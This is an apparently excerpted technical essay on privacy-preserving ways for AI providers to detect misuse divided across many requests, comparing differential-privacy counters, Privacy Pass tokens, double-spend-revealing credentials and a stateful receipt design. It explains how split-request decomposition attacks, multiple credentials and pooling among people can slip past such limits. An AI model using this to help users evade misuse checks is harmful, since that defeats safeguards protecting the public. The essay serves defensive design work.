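| 10 | None from this formula | 99% |

The counter detects one account as well as the inequality permits and almost always detects ten. A campaign with 3,500 accounts, like the one Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, would be unmistakable. But the alarm shows only that some accounts are sending the instruction, so the provider would need other records to identify them.

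Most divided projects don't leave such a distinctive sign. Suppose about 40 ordinary users ask for part A in a typical week, with random variation of about six either way. If a group uses four accounts to get A, B, C and D, each count rises by one. The formula allows a detection rate of up to 5.5%, but ordinary variation would hide the group even without added noise.

Detection limits also depend on whether the privacy guarantee covers each upload or each user. Google's current system protects each upload separately, so analysts who want user-level protection have to schedule uploads carefully. If the bakery made four uploads in a period, a guarantee of *ε* = 1 for each upload would give the bakery only *ε* = 4. Four weekly reports with *ε* = 1 can likewise together reveal as much as one with *ε* = 4, so the key service tracks how often a program has used each upload. Relaxing these privacy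 limits would make a single misuser easier to detect, but it would expose every honest user just as much.

Private statistics are better suited to checking a monitor than to replacing it. *Google Research — Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026), a summary of a Google post, describes using them to measure how well safety classifiers on Android phones detect real threats. The provider of a sealed monitor could similarly publish noisy totals of flags and successful appeals so that customers could see whether false alarms were rising.

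To act against a particular account, the provider needs a flag that depends strongly on that account's requests. A monitor that catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent users is 9,000 times more likely to flag a misuser than an innocent user, which requires an *ε* of at least 9.1. Differential privacy at *ε* = 1 therefore rules out such a monitor. The enclave can still keep the requests secret, but the flag has to reveal something about the person it names.

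## Can cryptography enforce limits on users who stay anonymous?

The provider could do without a flag that identifies users if each user's software had to prove, with every request, that the request stays within the rules. The software could do this with an *anonymous credential*, a cryptographic token that proves a right or a property, such as a paid subscription, without revealing who holds it. Simple credentials limit how often someone can use a service, and more elaborate ones reveal the identity of anyone who exceeds the limit. To stop misuse spread over many requests, a credential also has to record which answers its holder already has.

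### Tokens that work once

Privacy Pass is a system of single-use tokens. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes four roles. If the bakery used the system, its software would be the client. An *attester* would check that the bakery has a paid account, an *issuer* would sign tokens for clients that pass the check, and the AI service would accept one token with each request. The service can confirm that the issuer signed a token, but it can't find out for whom, even if the issuer and the attester help. It also can't tell whether two tokens came from the same client.

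This works because the issuer signs each token without seeing it. One method uses blind RSA signatures. In a small example, suppose we keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 33, the issuer's public number is 3, and its secret number is 7.

1. The bakery's software picks a random serial number, 8, and a random disguise, 2. It calculates 8 × 2³ = 64, which leaves 31, and sends the 31 to the issuer.
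2. The issuer raises 31 to the power of 7, which leaves 4, and returns the 4.
3. The software divides by the disguise and gets the signature, 2.
4. The service later receives the serial number 8 with the signature 2, and checks that 2³ = 8.

The issuer saw 31 and 4, while the service sees 8 and 2. Any other suitable serial number would also have produced 31 with the right disguise, so the issuer and the service can't match their records. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

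If the issuer gave each customer 50 tokens a day, the developer that sent Anthropic over 12,000 test requests would need at least 240 days with one account. Privacy Pass began as a defence against this kind of bulk abuse. But a project that requires A, B, C and D uses only four tokens, and a cap low enough to stop it would make the service useless to nearly everyone. The tokens also aren't tied to a person, so several customers could give theirs to the same user.

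Anonymity also depends on how the operators run the system. An issuer could track one customer by adding a single hidden bit to that customer's tokens, and 20 bits could distinguish a million customers. Network addresses can also reveal who a customer is, and so can timing, if the bakery fetches a token at five o'clock and uses it a minute later. Davidson and colleagues warn against checks that identify individual clients when the same company is attester, issuer and service. An AI company that checks its own customers' accounts would be in this position, so a separate organisation should do the checking.

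### A cap that exposes overuse

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026), a draft internet specification, describes a limitation of basic tokens, which is that each can be used only once. A customer who may send 1,000 requests a day has to obtain 1,000 tokens. In *How to Win the Clone Wars*, Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) proposed a dispenser that a user obtains once and that produces up to *n* tokens in each time period. Showing a token takes 35 of the scheme's main calculations. An earlier scheme, which allowed only one token per period, took about 1,400 to keep a cheat's chance of success to one in a million.

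If someone uses a token twice, the service can work out who they are. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a line and one point does not. Suppose that a user's identity is the number 7 and that all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 11. For one particular token, the user's software hides the identity in the line

*y = 7 + 3x*,

where the slope, 3, is random and secret. When the user shows the token, the service receives one point on the line. At *x* = 1, the point is (1, 10). This tells the service nothing, because every possible identity fits it: an identity of 0 would need a slope of 10, an identity of 1 a slope of 9, and so on.

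If the user shows the same token again at *x* = 2, then *y* is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, so the second point is (2, 2). From this and the first point, (1, 10), the service calculates a slope of (2 − 10)/(2 − 1) = −8, which is equivalent to 3 modulo 11. The identity is therefore 10 − 3 × 1 = 7.

Each new token has a new slope, so points from different tokens can't be combined. A user who may send three requests a day has three lines for that day, and a fourth request has to reuse one of them. To stop users from sending false points, the service also requires a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

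Electronic cash systems use the same principle to identify people who spend a coin twice. *Compact E-Cash* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya, 2005) fits a whole wallet of coins into about the space that one coin had needed. A later variant sets a public limit on anonymous spending with each merchant, and a user who exceeds it can lose their anonymity. An AI provider could limit each user to two requests of one sensitive kind a month. But separate limits on kinds A, B, C and D wouldn't stop somebody who needs only one request of each.

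Exposure is a severe penalty, since the 2006 scheme can also reveal everything else the user did with the credential, past and future. The bakery could expose itself by accident if it restored its computer from a backup and the software reused a token. Camenisch and colleagues therefore add a version that tolerates a set number of reuses, and they show how to prevent the issuer from framing an honest user.

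### Anonymous payment for AI requests

Crapis and Buterin's *ZK API Usage Credits* applies the same line to paid requests to a language model. A customer deposits money once and attaches a numbered ticket to each request. The slope depends on the customer's secret key and the ticket number, and *x* depends on the text of the request. Using one ticket for two different requests therefore reveals the key, and anyone who computes it can claim the deposit.

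The cost of an answer isn't known in advance, so each request sets aside a maximum price *C*. The server returns the difference as a signed refund ticket, which the customer keeps. With ticket number *i*, counting from zero, the customer proves that

*(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R*,

where *D* is the deposit and *R* is the total of the refunds so far. The proof doesn't reveal the total. Suppose that the deposit is $100, the maximum price is 50 cents and every answer actually costs 20 cents. The deposit would cover 200 requests without refunds and 498 with them.

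Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit that the provider can destroy, but not keep, if a request breaks the provider's rules. The provider gains nothing from a false accusation, and outsiders can see how often it destroys deposits. The deposit lets the provider punish requests that are objectionable by themselves, but not misuse split over many requests, because the protocol prevents the provider from connecting them. In the discussion below the proposal, one supporter calls the inability to connect requests its main benefit, giving the example of a provider that can't link a question about a local restaurant to a later one about overthrowing a government.

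In the same discussion, a former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that the length and speed of answers could reveal which requests came from the same customer. The engineer also found that, in a revised version of the protocol, the server would see the same encrypted refund total twice, once when signing it and again with the next request. In a simulation, this was enough to reconstruct each customer's whole sequence of requests. Crapis and Buterin then added a step that changes the encrypted total's appearance each time.

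### A history that the user carries

A limit on misuse spread over many requests has to depend on which answers a person already has. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* describes such a rule for market analysts, who must not see the confidential files of two competing companies. The computer groups competitors into classes. It lets an analyst open a company's file only if she has already opened that company's files, or if she has opened none in that company's class. A new analyst can open the files of either Oil Company A or Oil Company B. Once she has opened A's files, she can still open a bank's files, but not B's.

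To apply the rule, the computer keeps a table of which users have opened which files. Coull, Green and Hohenberger move this information to the user in *Controlling Access to an Oblivious Database Using Stateful Anonymous Credentials*. In one of their examples, the operator of a medical database has to limit what each doctor can open. But if the operator sees that a specialist in a rare disease has opened a patient's record, it learns something about the patient. The researchers rejected pseudonyms because it is hard to judge how much privacy users lose once their requests can be linked.

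Their system represents a rule as a graph of states and permitted steps. For the two oil companies, the states are "neither", "A" and "B". Steps lead from "neither" to each of the others, and from "A" and "B" only back to themselves. The provider signs every permitted step and publishes the graph. The user's credential contains a secret key, the current state and a random number that works once, all under the provider's signature. Opening a file then works like this:

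1. The user's software picks a signed step and seals the new state, with a new random number, in a *commitment*, which works like a locked envelope.
2. It sends the provider the commitment and the old random number. The provider stops if it has already received that number with a different commitment, so nobody can return to an earlier state.
3. The software proves in zero knowledge that it holds a signed credential with the old number, and that a signed step permits both the requested file and the move to the new state.
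4. The provider signs the commitment without opening it, and the user receives the file and a new credential.

The provider learns only that the step was allowed. It doesn't learn which file it supplied, because it publishes all the files in encrypted form and helps the user unlock one without seeing which. Preparing the graph takes longer for complicated rules, but each later step takes the same time however long the user's history is. A user with no permitted files left can send dummy requests, so that a sudden stop in requests doesn't reveal their state. *Access Controls for Oblivious and Anonymous Systems* (Coull, Green and Hohenberger, 2008) also shows how to implement the Chinese Wall rule with these credentials.

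### Receipts from a translator

A translator could use such credentials against misuse spread over many requests. The following design is original, though most of its parts have been published, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The user sends a request over a connection that hides their network address. The translator writes the formal problem and labels it with the capability that an answer would supply, which is A, B, C, D or none.
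2. The user's software holds a credential with a sealed inventory of earlier answers. It proves that the inventory would still be incomplete after adding the new label, and gives up the credential's one-use number.
3. The solver receives the formal problem alone and returns an answer.
4. The translator delivers the answer with a signed *receipt*, a new credential that contains the updated inventory.
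5. The translator deletes the request and keeps only the used number.

A user whose inventory is (1,0,1,0) can obtain B, which changes it to (1,1,1,0). If the user then asks for D, no valid proof exists, so the translator doesn't answer. Refusing a receipt wouldn't help a misuser, because the old credential no longer works.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| One-use numbers, sealed states and proofs that a step is allowed | Coull and colleagues describe them and prove them secure under stated assumptions |
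| Signed tickets that AI customers keep and later use in proofs | Crapis and Buterin propose them for refunds |
| An inventory of capabilities | Isak and Dressman tested one, held by the provider, on simulated histories |
| Labels from the translator, recorded in receipts | New and untested |

The main advantage over a pooled log is that other people's requests don't count against a user, so someone who only ever wants C can always get it. If the labels were perfect and every pooling group had exactly one credential, the design would do as well as the hypothetical monitor in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which stopped every project without refusing an ordinary request. Unlike the translator's own log, the design also leaves no collection of histories for a thief to copy or a court to demand.

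The design blocks misuse without identifying who attempted it. If a request for D arrives and no proof follows, the translator can infer that the sender already has A, B and C, but not who the sender is. It can't ban an account, warn a victim or investigate what the sender did with the first three answers.

Speed could also be a problem. Each request needs the receipt from the previous one, so a programming agent that normally sends twenty requests at once would have to send them one at a time. The security proof by Coull and colleagues also covers only one exchange at a time. The graph grows quickly. One project with four parts needs 15 states, one for every incomplete inventory. Three unrelated projects need 15³ = 3,375, which is still practical, but ten need about 577 billion. The provider could use a separate graph for each project, but the user's software would have to supply ten proofs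 with every request.

### Who assigns the labels?

The medical database contains a fixed set of files, so its operator can attach the rules to them in advance. An AI service receives free text, so a person or program has to read each request to label it. The credential hides the user's identity but not the text of the request. If the bakery includes its address in a request, whoever reads it can identify the bakery despite the credential.

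An enclave could label each request, so that no person reads it. This would suit the receipt design better than a sealed monitor with a memory, because the enclave could delete each request immediately. Someone who broke into it would see current traffic but not weeks of history.

Wrong labels would weaken the limit. If the labeller has an independent 90% chance of correctly labelling each of a project's four requests, the limit will stop only 66% of projects. At 99%, it will stop 96%. Honest users would also accumulate wrong labels. If each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of wrongly receiving the label A, and the same chance for B, C and D, a customer has about a 16% chance of collecting all four labels and being wrongly blocked within 1,000 requests.

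The translator deletes each request, so nobody can reread it to correct an old label. If users saw each label when it was assigned, they could object immediately, which is easier than appealing a suspension months later. But this would also show misusers what the provider watches for. Labels hidden from users, however, could contain tracking marks, like the hidden bits in Privacy Pass tokens.

### Only listed combinations

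The provider also has to define the forbidden combinations in advance, and a rule of the wrong form can misclassify some of them. *The Limes Security Model for Information Flow Control* (Hermann, 2011) notes that Brewer and Nash implicitly treated conflict of interest as an *equivalence relation*, which implies that if company A conflicts with B, and B with C, then A conflicts with C. Real companies don't always fit this pattern. If B sells both fuel and plastics, it may compete with a fuel company and a plastics company that don't compete with each other.

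Divided misuse fits the pattern even less well. A, B, C and D may be harmless in pairs and even in threes, so a rule that compares two answers at a time would either miss the project or forbid harmless pairs. A graph of inventories can forbid the complete set while allowing its smaller parts. Like Magnet, though, it covers only combinations that an expert has foreseen.

As with a sealed monitor, a rule against a newly discovered kind of misuse could not take earlier requests into account. The provider can add a label for future requests, but every user's entry for that label starts empty.

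Old entries build up here, as they do in Magnet's inventory. The provider could clear them by giving everyone a fresh credential every few months, but it would run the same risk of missing slow projects.

### One credential per person

A person with two credentials has two inventories, and might never complete either one. Brewer and Nash faced a similar problem and defined a user as a human being, because an analyst could otherwise use two programs to open both oil companies' files. An anonymous service can't easily apply this definition, since it doesn't know who it is dealing with.

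One option is to make new credentials expensive. If each one required a $100 deposit, a copying campaign with 3,500 accounts would have to tie up $350,000, but a project that used four credentials would tie up only $400. Deposits therefore discourage large campaigns much more than misuse divided among a few credentials, and they are a greater burden for a student than for a well-funded group.

Personhood credentials would directly limit how many times one person can enrol. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses privacy-preserving tools for distinguishing who is real online. For the receipt design, an issuer would have to check once that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, then give them exactly one credential. The person's software could combine a secret in this credential with the translator's name to calculate an enrolment number.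 If the same person tried to enrol again, the software would produce the same number, and the translator would refuse to open another empty inventory. The number would not reveal the person's name.

This could also help when several companies run translators for the same solver. If they agreed on one enrolment and accepted each other's receipts, the user would carry one inventory across all of them. The companies would need to share only their lists of enrolment numbers and used random numbers, not their customers' requests.

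The first risk, as with any identity check, is excluding people who can't pass it. On a service with ten million users, a check that 2% couldn't pass would shut out 200,000 people. Davidson and colleagues recommend offering several kinds of check to avoid this discrimination, but then a token is only as trustworthy as the check that is easiest to cheat. The translator could reduce the harm by answering requests labelled "none" without any credential, which would cover all the bakery's deliveries.

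Someone who steals a credential can fill the victim's inventory. The victim's later requests would be refused without the victim knowing why, and the provider, having no log, could not show that someone else had made the earlier ones. The issuer can cancel a stolen credential, but it then has to decide what inventory the replacement should contain. An empty inventory would weaken the limit, and restoring the old one requires a backup that somebody has to protect.

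The issuer would also gain considerable power. It could refuse to recognise a person and so exclude them from every service that relies on it. It could also invent people and give their credentials to its friends, and the translator could not detect this. Several independent issuers would each have less power, but a person who enrolled with three of them could hold three inventories unless the issuers compared records. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of issuers and attesters to protect privacy concentrates control, and suggest joint governance by several interested groups as one remedy.

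### Several real people

Even perfect personhood credentials don't stop real people from pooling their answers. If Ann obtains A and B, and Ben obtains C and D, each has a valid credential and an incomplete inventory. Coull and colleagues guarantee only that colluding users can't get more than their individual policies allow. The translator receives the same proofs whether or not Ann and Ben share their answers, so the proof about unlinkable accounts still applies.

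A stricter rule would require a larger group. If each person may obtain at most *m* of a project's *n* parts, a group needs at least *n/m* members, rounded up, to obtain them all. For a project with four parts, a limit of three requires two people and a limit of one requires four. But a limit of one would also block every ordinary user who needs two of the parts.

Brewer and Nash include a rule that stops an analyst from copying an oil company's secrets into a bank's file, where a colleague working for the oil company's competitor could read them. The rule covers only computer files, so the analyst could still tell the colleague the secrets in person. Stock exchange rules in the United Kingdom gave Chinese Walls the force of law, and an employer knows its analysts' names. An analyst who talked would therefore risk punishment, but anonymous users who share answers would not.
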